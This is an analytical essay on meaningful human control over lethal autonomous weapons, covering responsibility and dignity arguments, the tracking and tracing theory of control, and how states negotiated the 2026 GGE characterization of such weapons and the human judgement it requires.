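1. A court can convict a person of a war crime only if that person acted with the required intent or knowledge.
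2. When a weapon selects targets in a changing environment, the people involved may have been unable to foresee what it would attack.
3. An attack that would be a war crime if a soldier carried it out may therefore leave nobody criminally responsible.
4. To prevent this, at least one person must understand the weapon well enough, and have enough control over it, to answer for what it does.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of an enemy who moves a radar next to a school while a Harpy is circling. The commander may truthfully say in defence that the radar was somewhere else at launch, and the engineers and the officials who reviewed the weapon may truthfully say that they could not test every situation.

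The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a conscientious commander uses such a weapon only where the conditions for a permissible attack hold, and that a commander who uses it anywhere else is to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the commander can know these conditions hold only if confident that the real battlefield resembles the expected one, and that this confidence is hardest to justify in cluttered places with fast-moving forces. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), thinks the responsibility gap is significantly overstated and sees no significant difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons in this respect. Roff has suggested treating advanced weapons like the marine mammals that navies use to locate mines, where someone who fails to train or look after the animal properly is guilty of dereliction of duty.

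These replies show that someone will often be to blame for something. But dereliction of duty is a lesser charge than killing civilians, and a commander who took every reasonable care is not guilty even of dereliction. So the argument works for long missions in cluttered places, but is much weaker for a weapon whose targets a commander can predict.

The argument from dignity, which Amoroso and Tamburrini take largely from Sparrow, would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake:

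1. Even in war, a decision to kill people must be compatible with acknowledging them as persons.
2. When a weapon attacks whoever matches its target profile, nobody decides whether that particular person should live or die.
3. Killing by target profile is therefore disrespectful, even when the person is a lawful target.

Heller disputes the second premise. In his view, autonomous weapons do not decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people gave them. The human who determined which kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack has therefore decided to kill. He also thinks that critics romanticize war as soldiers killing face to face, when the crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below.

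Someone did decide to kill people of a certain kind, but the premise is about particular people, so this part of the reply doesn't address it. The comparison with bombing is more troubling. If the bomber's crew also fails to acknowledge its victims as persons, then by this argument much ordinary warfare is wrong too. If the crew does acknowledge them just by choosing a particular building, it is hard to see why choosing a particular area and hour is so different. The argument also covers fewer cases than the other two, since nobody's dignity is at stake when a Harpy hits an unattended antenna. It is a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as the ICRC wants, but a poor basis for defining autonomous weapons in general.

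### A test that survives technical change

Many critics object that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful from unlawful targets. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes the core of this objection as a claim that technical limits leave computers without the necessary human-level judgement. Anyone who relies on this claim alone has to give up the objection if the technology becomes good enough. Article 36 deliberately avoids that position. Its legal argument does not depend on what future weapons can do, because the law addresses people however good the weapons become.

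A human-centred test also avoids the problems that learning and abort commands caused for technical definitions. If an engineer replaces a rule-based seeker with a neural network, the test is still whether the commander understood what the weapon would attack.

The answer may change, though, because a neural network may be harder to predict than the seeker it replaces, which would leave the same commander with the same training less control. Somebody therefore has to apply this kind of test again whenever the technology changes, and people may not always be able to pass it. Heller expects combat between machines to become too fast for any human control. Supporters of the test would say that weapons too fast to control ought to fail it.

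### Tracking and tracing

The four elements help people to control a weapon, but they don't define control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a theory of control based on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In their account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under the influence of a potent drug fails the first requirement, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. The paper treats a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and adapts the two requirements to it.

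Their *tracking* condition requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. They explain "respond" with an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that a commander uses a system to find out whether children are near a target. The system tracks this fact if

- it would report children if children were there, and
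- it would not report children if there were none.

Both statements are about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that was good at telling wolves from huskies, but did it by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon also has to change its behaviour when the facts give people a reason to want something else, for instance by holding fire when children appear.

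The reasons can belong to designers, legislators or other people in the chain rather than the operator, and they can be bad reasons. In this theory, meaningful human control is necessary for a good system but does not guarantee one.

The *tracing* condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use. According to Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, this person must understand the system's capabilities and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Responsibility can begin well before the harm. A drunk driver may be too drunk to make decisions when they crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

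A system can meet one condition and fail the other. A coastal gun might reliably hold fire whenever a fishing boat or a surrendering crew is in range, as its navy would want. But if the company that trained it has closed, nobody in the navy understands when it might fail, and the duty officer's only instruction is to leave it switched on, the gun meets the tracking condition but not the tracing condition. A pressure mine in an unfenced road meets only the tracing condition. The soldier who lays it knows exactly how it works and may accept full responsibility, but the mine responds to weight and will destroy a school bus as readily as an armoured car. Both conditions are necessary, so neither weapon is under meaningful human control.

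The theory also implies that a system that tracks human reasons well can be under control while nobody steers it. This answers the complaint in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that it is paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit them to meet control requirements. The complaint is fair if control means steering, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that high autonomy can and should go together with human control.

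But tracking is hard to test, partly because people may disagree about which reasons are relevant. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can track someone's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track their more distant ones. A drone might follow an order to destroy every vehicle on a road and so defeat the operation's purpose, which was to let civilians leave.

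Kozlovski raises the further problem that reasons do not always favour a single course of action. Proportionality seems to be an example, because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and two conscientious commanders with the same facts may reach different conclusions. In such a case the weapon has no single right answer to track, so somebody has to choose. This is perhaps a better argument for human judgement than any claim that people judge well.

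### Are people better judges than machines?

Heller's main objection is that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. He cites studies of how people perform under stress. When researchers subjected US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs to sleep loss, extreme weather and other hardships of simulated combat, their mental performance declined by more than it would from alcohol intoxication. In a shoot-or-don't-shoot test, anxious police officers made the wrong decision nearly 20 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as calm ones. Experienced naval officers assessing the threat from approaching aircraft showed the same biases as trainees. Heller adds that people who supervise machines have further problems, such as trusting the machines too much.

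He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do, and that meaningful human control would keep the worst part of the process. He prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls meaningful human certification. Under this approach, people choose a lawful target or class of targets before the fighting and make sure the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. They do this calmly and with time to consult others.

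The studies are good evidence against the idealised picture of the soldier. But they compare stressed people with calm ones and do not measure how often any weapon would make the same mistakes, so the conclusion about weapons is a prediction.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that even if the forecast came true, machines would still make different kinds of mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a human would easily avoid. A weapon could therefore be better than soldiers on average and still do something disastrous that a person would have prevented. Because the law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to act as a fail-safe. This works only if the person can catch such errors in time, which Heller doubts.

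The arguments from law and responsibility do not depend on whether humans or machines perform better. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for managing emergencies, states that meaningful human control does not imply that human judgement is always better than automated performance. A court needs a judge who can give reasons and take responsibility, even if a statistical model would predict reoffending more accurately. Some people will find this unconvincing when a worse decision means more civilian deaths, and the argument would be weak if machines became far more accurate than humans.

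Heller and his opponents also agree in part. Choosing the targets and certifying the weapon are acts of human judgement, and Roff and Moyes want control during design, development and training too. They differ over whether judgement in advance is enough. The planner is calm but does not know who will be standing next to the radar in six hours, while someone watching the radar may know but is under pressure and has seconds to react. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that control at the planning stage may be adequate for targets that people already know about and can locate, and inadequate for targets that turn up later. Heller's case is likewise strongest for fixed military targets in places without civilians, where little is likely to change after certification.

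### Is the phrase too vague?

The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" does not tell a commander what to do. Article 36 accepts that the word is vague but thinks critics who focus on this miss the point, because any alternative, such as "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient", would be just as vague until somebody specified the control it referred to. The group chose "meaningful" to show that the control still had to be specified, and always presented the phrase as a way to structure a debate.

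Vagueness can help at the start of a negotiation. Amoroso and Tamburrini list "constructive ambiguity" among the reasons for the phrase's success, since governments with different positions could all support it. The law of armed conflict also relies on vague words like "excessive" and "feasible", which commanders and courts interpret case by case.

But ambiguity can also conceal a lack of agreement. Heller notes that in a joint statement at the UN in 2022, seventy states, including the United States and Britain, acknowledged disagreement over what meaningful human control requires. Roff and Moyes admitted in 2016 that it might be difficult to specify how much predictability, information or accountability is enough. Their reply to the charge of vagueness was reasonable in a paper that proposed a topic for discussion, but it would not be a good defence of putting the phrase into a treaty without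 defining it further.

### Is the definition circular?

In a 2016 paper, Article 36 put its requirement for human control into the definition of LAWS, proposing that states define them as weapons that operate with elements of autonomy and "without the necessary forms of human control". "Necessary" here means necessary for the weapon to be acceptable, so the statement that LAWS are unacceptable is true by definition, and no facts about sensors, errors or casualties could count against it. A government that wants to keep a particular weapon can therefore agree that LAWS are unacceptable and deny that its weapon is one.

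This is not always a defect. If murder means unlawful killing, it is also trivial that murder is unlawful, but laws against murder still work because they specify which killings count. A definition of LAWS can work in the same way if people can check for the necessary control without first deciding whether the weapon is acceptable. For example, they could ask whether the commander knew which objects would match the target profile.

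The circularity does real damage when the definition sets the scope of regulation, as with the ministry in the first section that exempts its own weapon. The damage does not require bad faith. Imagine a treaty with three articles:

1. This treaty applies to LAWS, meaning autonomous weapons without the necessary human control.
2. States shall keep LAWS under the necessary human control.
3. States shall test LAWS and train the people who use them.

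Nobody can comply with the second article, because a weapon under the necessary control is not a LAWS. The third applies only to weapons that have already failed. A navy that believes its officers have adequate control over a new drone has no duty to test the drone, even though a test might show that the belief is wrong. Clearer criteria for "necessary" would not fix this, because a state would still have to assess its weapon before it knew whether the treaty required an assessment.

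Now suppose the treaty's first article covers every weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, and its second article prohibits using such a weapon without the necessary human control. The treaty then covers the navy's drone whatever the navy believes about its officers, so the duties to test and train apply. The prohibited uses are still unacceptable by definition, but a prohibition can reasonably describe what it bans as unacceptable.

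Article 36's proposal is somewhere between these two treaties. Like the second, it describes a broad category of weapons with elements of autonomy, some of which are unacceptable because of their design or the way people use them. But it calls the unacceptable ones LAWS, so a treaty that regulated "LAWS" in this sense would have the faults of the first. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) similarly describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". The group wanted a ban, and the description is not seriously circular for that purpose, but it would be a bad way to decide which weapons need testing.

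A prohibition of this kind can still be meaningless if nobody specifies what human control is necessary. Britain, for example, has pledged not to develop fully autonomous weapons, but it judges for itself what human involvement is appropriate. It could deploy almost any weapon and truthfully say that, by its own standard, it had kept its pledge.

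## How did states describe these weapons in their 2026 text?

Paragraph 25 of the September 2026 report describes a LAWS by what it can do. Its opening sentence, which Aurel Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!, has five parts:

- A LAWS combines at least one weapon with technological components, all "operating together".
- The combination is "capable of" certain tasks.
- Those tasks are to identify, select and engage a target.
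- It can engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It can do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Three sub-paragraphs adjust this sentence. The first, a, concerns people who choose or describe the targets in advance, and b concerns weapons used without killing anyone. The last, c, allows states to change the description later.

Nearly every phrase in the text replaced an earlier one that some government would not accept. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in the Government of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that states disagreed mainly about whether to cover existing defensive systems, what role a human operator must play, and how to distinguish lethal from non-lethal weapons. The table shows how the opening sentence changed.

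| Version | How the parts are linked | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "integrated combination" | "identify and/or select", and engage |
| 18 December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | "can identify, select, and engage" |
| 5 June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | "can identify, select, and engage" |
| 31 August 2026, afternoon | components that "operate together" | "identify, select, and engage", "with lethal force" |
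| Adopted 4 September 2026 | components "operating together" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging", with loss of life |

### Which parts belong to the weapon?

An autonomous weapon can consist of separate parts, such as a radar on one truck, a computer on another and a launcher ten kilometres away. The November 2024 wording for such a system, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes, was "integrated combination", and the December 2025 draft added the word "functionally".

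Governments had different concerns about this phrase, as the United Nations (2026) transcript of the morning of 31 August 2026 shows. (The United Nations produces these transcripts by speech recognition, so they contain small errors.) Russia insisted that the description cover systems whose parts are in separate units. Israel feared that "functionally integrated" would include outside sources of information that a weapon relies on, and suggested "their integral technological components" instead.

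That afternoon the chair replaced the phrase with "operate together", which he said meant the same thing in simpler language. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon session, Pakistan could accept this on the understanding that it covered parts spread over separate units. According to the United Nations transcript of the next morning's session, however, Israel said that the new words addressed several of its concerns about the potentially broad scope of the old ones.

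Sari doubts that the meaning stayed the same. In Sari's reading, "functionally integrated" included a component only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon. "Operating together" doesn't clearly include this test. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the sensor that finds a target and the computer that checks it may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

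Sari thinks the word "capable" makes this worse, because a sensor might count if it could merely contribute to an autonomous attack. States might then have to include the sensor in the weapon review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, and it is unclear whether they intended that.

The wording of paragraph 25 offers some protection against the widest reading, because the combination as a whole must be capable of finding and attacking a target. A camera is therefore not a LAWS by itself, but it can be part of one, and an army with forty sensors and ten launchers already has four hundred possible pairs. Australia said the text was not meant to capture decision-support systems that provide information to a LAWS. But "operating together" describes such a system and the weapon fairly well, so writing the exclusion into the paragraph would have been safer.

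### The dispute over "identify"

To identify a target is roughly to recognise an object as, say, an enemy tank, while to select it is to choose it for attack. States considered three ways of combining these tasks:

1. "Identify and/or select, and engage" requires the system to engage the target and do at least one of the other two tasks.
2. "Select and engage" requires both of those tasks, whoever does the identifying.
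3. "Identify, select and engage" requires all three.

Each version covers fewer weapons than the one before. Suppose an operator marks five vehicles as hostile and a munition chooses two of them to strike. The operator identified the targets and the munition selected and engaged them, so the first two versions cover the munition and the third arguably does not. If instead the munition identifies the vehicles, a person selects two and the munition then attacks them by itself, only the first version could apply. That case looks much like an ordinary attack with human approval, which is a good reason to avoid "or".

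In the months after the May 2025 draft, the chair asked delegations whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target by itself. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces the question. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that delegates at the September session disagreed about adding "identify" to a version that said only "select and engage". The wording was still unsettled during that session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists revised versions of the section from 3 and 4 September and a further note from the chair on the critical functions from 5 September.

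The December draft required a weapon to perform all three tasks, but it also included a new sub-paragraph, which the chair explained at a consultation in January (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). Under it, a weapon could still meet the description even if a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. Without this, a government could have argued that the people who loaded the Harpy's library of hostile radar signals had already identified its targets. The Harpy would then perform only two of the three tasks and would not be a LAWS.

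Norway told the August 2026 session that making identification a necessary condition had been "a big concession", but it could accept the change because of the new sub-paragraph. The trade was reasonable because the added word could have excluded nearly every weapon with a preset target profile, and the sub-paragraph prevented that.

### Capability, design and loss of life

Russia proposed including the words "causing death to a person" in the opening sentence, because the group's mandate concerns *lethal* autonomous weapons. Norway objected that nobody would then know whether a weapon was a LAWS until someone had fired it and seen the result. The United States, Israel and India preferred "with lethal force", which the chair put into his afternoon version.

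Panama asked whether an autonomous weapon would fall outside the description if it attacked a civilian who lost a limb but survived. The law protects civilians against injury as well as death, and it does not define lethal force. The chair replied that he needed the wording to get consensus. He said that sub-paragraph b protected states that shared Panama's concern, because it keeps a weapon in the category even if a particular use only injures people or damages objects. Brazil suggested "physical force" and Switzerland just "force", but the adopted text refers to loss of life.

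China wanted to go further and include only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of equipment for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield, which might hit and kill somebody in extreme circumstances. Israel and India also favoured "designed to", but without "primarily". Israel argued that definitions of weapons refer to design because design reflects intended use, which matters when states review weapons.

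The chair answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved highly effective against tanks. Norway added that intent is hard to prove and that most weapons are designed to produce some physical effect rather than specifically to kill people. China's wording would probably have excluded the Harpy, which is designed to destroy radars, even though its warhead can also kill the radar crew nearby.

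The chair's afternoon version also raised the question of design by accident. It described components that "operate together to identify, select, and engage" a target, omitting the earlier "can". Ireland noticed that this could be read as referring to what the designers intended. Britain, Russia, the United States and others asked to restore "can", and the adopted text says "is capable of".

A few hours before the adoption on 4 September, the chair confirmed that the definition depends on what a system can do rather than what it was designed to do. According to the United Nations transcript, this also applies to the manner of engagement. "Results in loss of life" therefore describes a capability, and a system can be a LAWS even if it kills nobody. For example, a Harpy that destroys an unattended antenna still qualifies, but an autonomous jammer that can only interrupt a radio link presumably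 does not.

China's example is still a problem, because many heavy objects can kill someone they land on. Paragraph 25 does not specify how likely a death must be for a system to count as capable of causing one. But this problem affects a few marginal devices, whereas a test based on design purpose could have excluded most weapons that attack vehicles, ships and radars.

### Who determined the target?

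The first sentence of sub-paragraph a keeps a system in the category even if a person has designed, programmed or otherwise determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". It developed from the December provision on target parameters. The second sentence, which the 5 June draft introduced, excludes a system if the personnel who plan, order or conduct an attack have themselves determined which specific target or group of targets it will engage.

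Norway called the June draft "a marked step back" but understood the reason for it. Some delegations wanted to avoid covering existing weapons that have caused little controversy, such as close-in guns on ships and certain fire-and-forget munitions, which need no guidance from the operator after launch.

The word "group" was a problem because, as the ICRC pointed out, "tanks in general" might be a group of targets. A commander could then send a weapon to look for tanks, let it choose which ones to destroy, and say that a human had determined the group. Pakistan warned that, in that case, the second sentence would undo the first.

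The chair proposed the phrase "specific group of targets". The ICRC, Norway, Bangladesh and others preferred "group of *specific* targets", so that a person would have to determine each target in the group. The chair rejected this wording because it would make "group" superfluous. Mexico suggested deleting "group" and writing "specific target or targets", which would have been clearer.

Pakistan could accept the chair's phrase if the record showed that characteristics alone do not make a specific group. On 4 September the chair recorded much the same thing, saying that a specific group is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people determine only a class of targets and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system remains in the category.

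Two attacks with the same munition show what this includes and excludes. In the first, an officer watching live video sees six armoured vehicles parked in an orchard and checks that they belong to the enemy. The officer launches a munition against those six, and its seeker selects which to hit first. The second sentence excludes the munition because the personnel have determined a specific group, even though nobody chose the order of the strikes.

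In the second attack, the officer has only a report that enemy armour is somewhere in a valley. The officer sets the munition to search a hundred square kilometres for two hours and strike any vehicle that matches its profile of a tank. The munition finds the same six vehicles in the same orchard and destroys them. This time it is a LAWS, because it determined which vehicles to attack and the officer supplied only a class of target.

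Under the chair's understanding, the second sentence also probably does not exclude the ships' guns that some governments wanted to exclude. The crew of a Phalanx in automatic mode has defined a class, roughly fast objects approaching the ship, but has not determined which missile to shoot down. The gun can presumably kill the pilot of an aircraft that fits that description. States could still exclude such guns later under sub-paragraph c. The December draft allowed only for exclusions, while the version put to delegates in August also mentioned inclusions.

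The two examples are hard to reconcile with the principle that capability governs, because the munition is capable of the second attack even while an officer is using it for the first. If a state classifies the munition by capability, it is always a LAWS, but if the state looks at the particular attack, it is a LAWS only in the second. A weapon review takes place before anyone knows how an officer will use the weapon, so for a review the munition should count as a LAWS if it can make the second kind of attack. The exclusion makes more sense for rules about conducting an attack. Neither sentence of sub-paragraph a draws this distinction. Norway called the relationship between the two sentences "constructive ambiguity" that states could address in future work.

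### Targets that wait

Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if the personnel determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement" as well as the specific target. Without that condition, the exclusion could cover a loitering munition that a commander sends after one particular missile launcher and leaves waiting for hours or days. A human has chosen the target, but a refugee column may have stopped beside the launcher by the time the munition attacks.

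The chair tried a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement". Pakistan considered this the most important improvement in the text. But Singapore objected that nobody who fires a missile or torpedo at a moving target knows exactly when it will hit, and Türkiye objected that fire-and-forget weapons would no longer be excluded. Britain proposed "circumstances" instead of "moment", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack".

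India wanted to deal with time in the later paragraphs on measures for using LAWS, which already covered matters such as geographical limits. But those measures apply only to LAWS. If Brazil's munition is outside the category because a person chose the launcher, a limit on how long a LAWS may operate does not apply to it. IHL still applies, as France stressed, and it requires the attacker to take precautions. But the munition would not be covered by the specific safeguards, even though they matter more for it than for a weapon that strikes within a minute.

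The understandings that the chair recorded on 4 September concern who determined the targets and do not mention time. On that test alone, the category includes a munition that spends five minutes looking for any launcher but not one that waits three days for a launcher a person chose. Yet the person who sent the first munition may know far more about who is nearby than the person who sent the second.

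### Selection as a shared task

Sari (2026) argues in a working paper that the operator and the machine always share the task of selecting targets. With the Harpy, for example, the people who compiled its library and chose its patrol area did part of the selecting. Even an ordinary guided missile does some of the selecting itself. A pilot may choose a particular tank, but the missile's seeker still has to follow the right object in its field of view and could turn towards a truck beside it.

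If Sari is right, it is misleading to ask whether the human or the machine selected the target, because people narrow the possibilities and the machine narrows them further. Sub-paragraph a is then best read as a rule about how far people have to narrow them for the weapon to fall outside the category. A general description of the target is not enough, and people have to specify particular objects or a group they have identified.

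This rule is workable for six vehicles in an orchard but less clear for larger groups. If a commander orders a swarm of drones to attack an enemy brigade whose several hundred vehicles are spread over a district, the drones have to identify which vehicles belong to it, probably from their shape and markings, and may find some in places the commander has never seen. Under the chair's wording, a government could argue that this is a specific group because the commander has identified a particular brigade. The better argument is that the commander has only named a class of objects, because the system still determines which ones to attack.

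### What states agreed on

In a post whose full title ends with "Consensus Without Agreement?", Sari expects the unresolved issues to return in any future negotiations. The record supports this, since Israel and Pakistan accepted "operating together" for different reasons, and the distinction between a formation and a class depends on the chair's spoken explanation.

States also want different things from the text. At a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the UN transcript, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions on these weapons. Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) finds that the report does not fully reflect the progress made but is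 a sufficient basis for negotiations.

Much of this disagreement is open, though. Sub-paragraph c expressly allows for modification, and several delegations said they were accepting a compromise. States also agreed on an opening sentence that does not require a weapon to learn, to understand its commander's purpose or to be impossible to stop. China joined the consensus even though this description omits several of the five traits on China's own list. It can still argue that only weapons with all five traits should be banned, but it has accepted a much broader description of the weapons under discussion.

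The 2026 text describes these weapons by their functions and adds a condition about what they can do to people. Two proposals would have added a standard for acceptable weapons to this description. South Africa wanted it to say "positively identify", so that it would cover only systems able to identify targets with some certainty. Norway replied that a weapon unable to do this is even more worrying and should be covered. Cuba wanted the description to mention meaningful human control explicitly, as an additional criterion for excluding a system.

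The chair told delegates that "this characterization is not about human control" and asked them not to try to solve every problem in paragraph 25. Other paragraphs, which the group negotiated as a separate package, cover the required human judgement, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 3 September.

Under sub-paragraph a, people matter only for what they did, regardless of how carefully they did it. An officer who carelessly chooses six civilian trucks has still determined a specific group, so the munition is not a LAWS, though the attack may be a war crime. An officer who sends the same munition to search an empty stretch of desert, after days of careful checks, is using a LAWS. Pakistan similarly said that the paragraph sets the scope of the work and does not itself prohibit or permit anything.

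## What human judgement does the 2026 text ask for?

Later paragraphs of the September 2026 report depend on how carefully people choose targets, although paragraph 25 does not. The chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of that meeting, he described the later paragraphs as requiring control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. Governments disagreed about whether there is also a separate duty to exercise judgement, which a state could breach without breaking any other rule.

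### How the wording changed

The group started with very general terms. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use these weapons. Another is that "human-machine interaction", at whatever stage of a weapon's life it takes place, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. This second principle ruled out very little, since an officer interacts with a machine whether programming a seeker or watching a screen.

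The group's 2019 report added that complying with the rules on attack requires people to make certain judgements in good faith, using the information available at the time. The US delegation was still borrowing from that passage on the morning of 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

In 2023 the group agreed that "control" was needed, but did not call it human control. The group dropped a longer text on the final night. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the March 2026 session, a Pakistani delegate recalls sitting until one or two in the morning and "deleting almost everything from the report".

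| Text | Human role | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 guiding principles | Human responsibility and human-machine interaction | People must retain responsibility; interaction should ensure compliance |
| 2023 report | Control | Needed for compliance |
| November 2024 draft | Context-appropriate human control and judgement | Using a LAWS without it is prohibited |
| December 2025 draft | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | "Needed" for compliance; states "should ensure" it |
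| Chair's proposals, 11 August 2026 | Control and human judgement, with direct or indirect control | Needed for compliance |
| Report adopted on 4 September 2026, as the chair summarised it | Control and human judgement | Required to ensure compliance |

The paragraph numbers are easy to confuse because they kept changing. For example, the rule about changes to a weapon's mission was III.7C in December 2025, 38C in the August proposals, 37D on 3 September and 36D the next day, a few hours before the adoption.

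Sweden told the September session that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was already a compromise for the many states that wanted "meaningful human control". By then the chair's proposal no longer included "context-appropriate", and Cuba asked for it to be restored. The United States had long been concerned about the phrase and preferred to list the factors that matter, such as the operational context, people's capabilities and limitations, and the characteristics of the weapon.

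"Context-appropriate" could mean that the necessary measures vary, so that a weapon in a city needs tighter limits than one at sea. It could also mean that less judgement is enough when judgement is difficult, for example when the enemy is jamming the radio. Stop Killer Robots objected to similar wording about an "appropriate level" of judgement and control. It argued that the level should always be sufficient and that only the measures should vary. A list of factors avoids the second meaning only if it is clear that the factors affect the choice of measures. Neither the chair's summary of the adopted text nor Türkiye's statement on the day of adoption uses "context-appropriate".

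### Does control have to be human?

In August the chair changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" because some delegations found "human" next to "control" ambiguous. "Human" seems to apply to both nouns in the old order, but only to "judgement" in the new one. The United States said the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that weapons have for decades included automated controls that give effect to what people have judged necessary. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the afternoon of 1 September, Israel argues that the old order invited people to read it as requiring continuous supervision.

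Portugal replied that the new order could allow control without a human in the loop. Cuba asked how anyone could control a weapon effectively without first exercising judgement.

A timer that destroys a Harpy after two hours is a fairly easy case because, although the control is automatic, a person chose the two hours and can explain why. Suppose instead that the munition carries software that estimates how many civilians are near a radar and breaks off the attack if there are too many. This is also a control, and perhaps a useful one, but the person who set the threshold may know nothing about this radar or what destroying it would achieve. The new word order doesn't determine whether such software could replace a commander's own assessment. That depends on what the judgement has to cover and when someone has to exercise it.

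The chair tried to deal with this in a second sentence, under which people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they had determined that the attack would comply with IHL. He called the two sentences a package deal, and Italy and Greece accepted the new order partly because of the second one. The United States objected to the condition. It agreed that attackers have to make certain judgements in good faith, but it did not think that existing law requires a specific determination of legality, or that one is always possible in practice.

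### Judgement before launch or throughout the attack

Ireland worried that a single decision before activation could stand in for human judgement indefinitely, even as circumstances changed. It therefore proposed requiring people to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". It said this did not mean constant direct control and that states already met the standard in practice.

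Singapore replied that the proposal did seem to imply constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene.

The example is a convincing argument against requiring people to intervene in every engagement. But Ireland referred to the operation of the system, which for a ship's gun could last all night. The crew may be unable to stop the gun from firing at a missile five seconds away, but they can switch it off when a civilian aircraft is due. Ireland's wording is harder to apply to a munition that searches for hours and that nobody can contact after launch. People lose the capacity to give effect to their judgement as soon as they launch it, so either the munition fails the test or a limit set before launch has to count as retained capacity.

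The ICRC's position in the same afternoon's transcript suggests a solution. It agreed with Ireland, Switzerland and others that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, but people have to control its *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. On this view, a munition without a radio link could be acceptable on a ten-minute search of an empty valley, because a person could foresee what it would hit, but unacceptable on a six-hour search of a district with roads and villages. Switzerland added that assessing the attack beforehand is not enough unless the assessment has a practical effect on how the weapon operates. If an officer correctly concludes that ten minutes is safe but launches a munition that will search for six hours, the officer's judgement has not limited the attack.

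### The measures

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 listed five measures through which states should ensure human judgement and control.

One measure was to operate LAWS under a responsible chain of command and control. A human in that chain must assess the legal obligations, particularly as they concern the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and there must be due regard for ethical considerations. The measure does not specify who makes the assessment or when. It might be the officer who launches a Harpy or a lawyer who approved a general plan weeks earlier. The chair kept the chain of command in his revised draft of 3 September. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that day, he also split one of the sub-paragraphs, apparently this one, because some delegations thought its most important part came at the beginning.

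Another measure was to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects. The draft suggested limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area, and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously. All of these except the limit on engagements had also appeared in the 2023 report.

In August the chair proposed deleting the limit on the number of engagements, since the text already referred to the scale of the operation. Türkiye supported the deletion, arguing that planners cannot sensibly fix a number in advance when several platforms work together. Italy thought the limit would not be an effective form of control and could lead to a proliferation of systems, presumably because an army limited to ten attacks per system could buy more systems. Ireland, Portugal, the ICRC and others wanted to keep the limit, and Stop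 Killer Robots could not see how a weapon with unlimited engagements would be lawful or acceptable.

A limit on the number of engagements can stop a repeated mistake that limits on area and time would not. A group of drones confined to one district for one afternoon could still make two hundred attacks. If their software mistook ambulances for troop carriers, a limit of ten engagements would stop them and give someone a chance to notice the mistake. Italy is right that a limit on each drone is easy to get around, but this is a reason to apply the limit to the whole operation.

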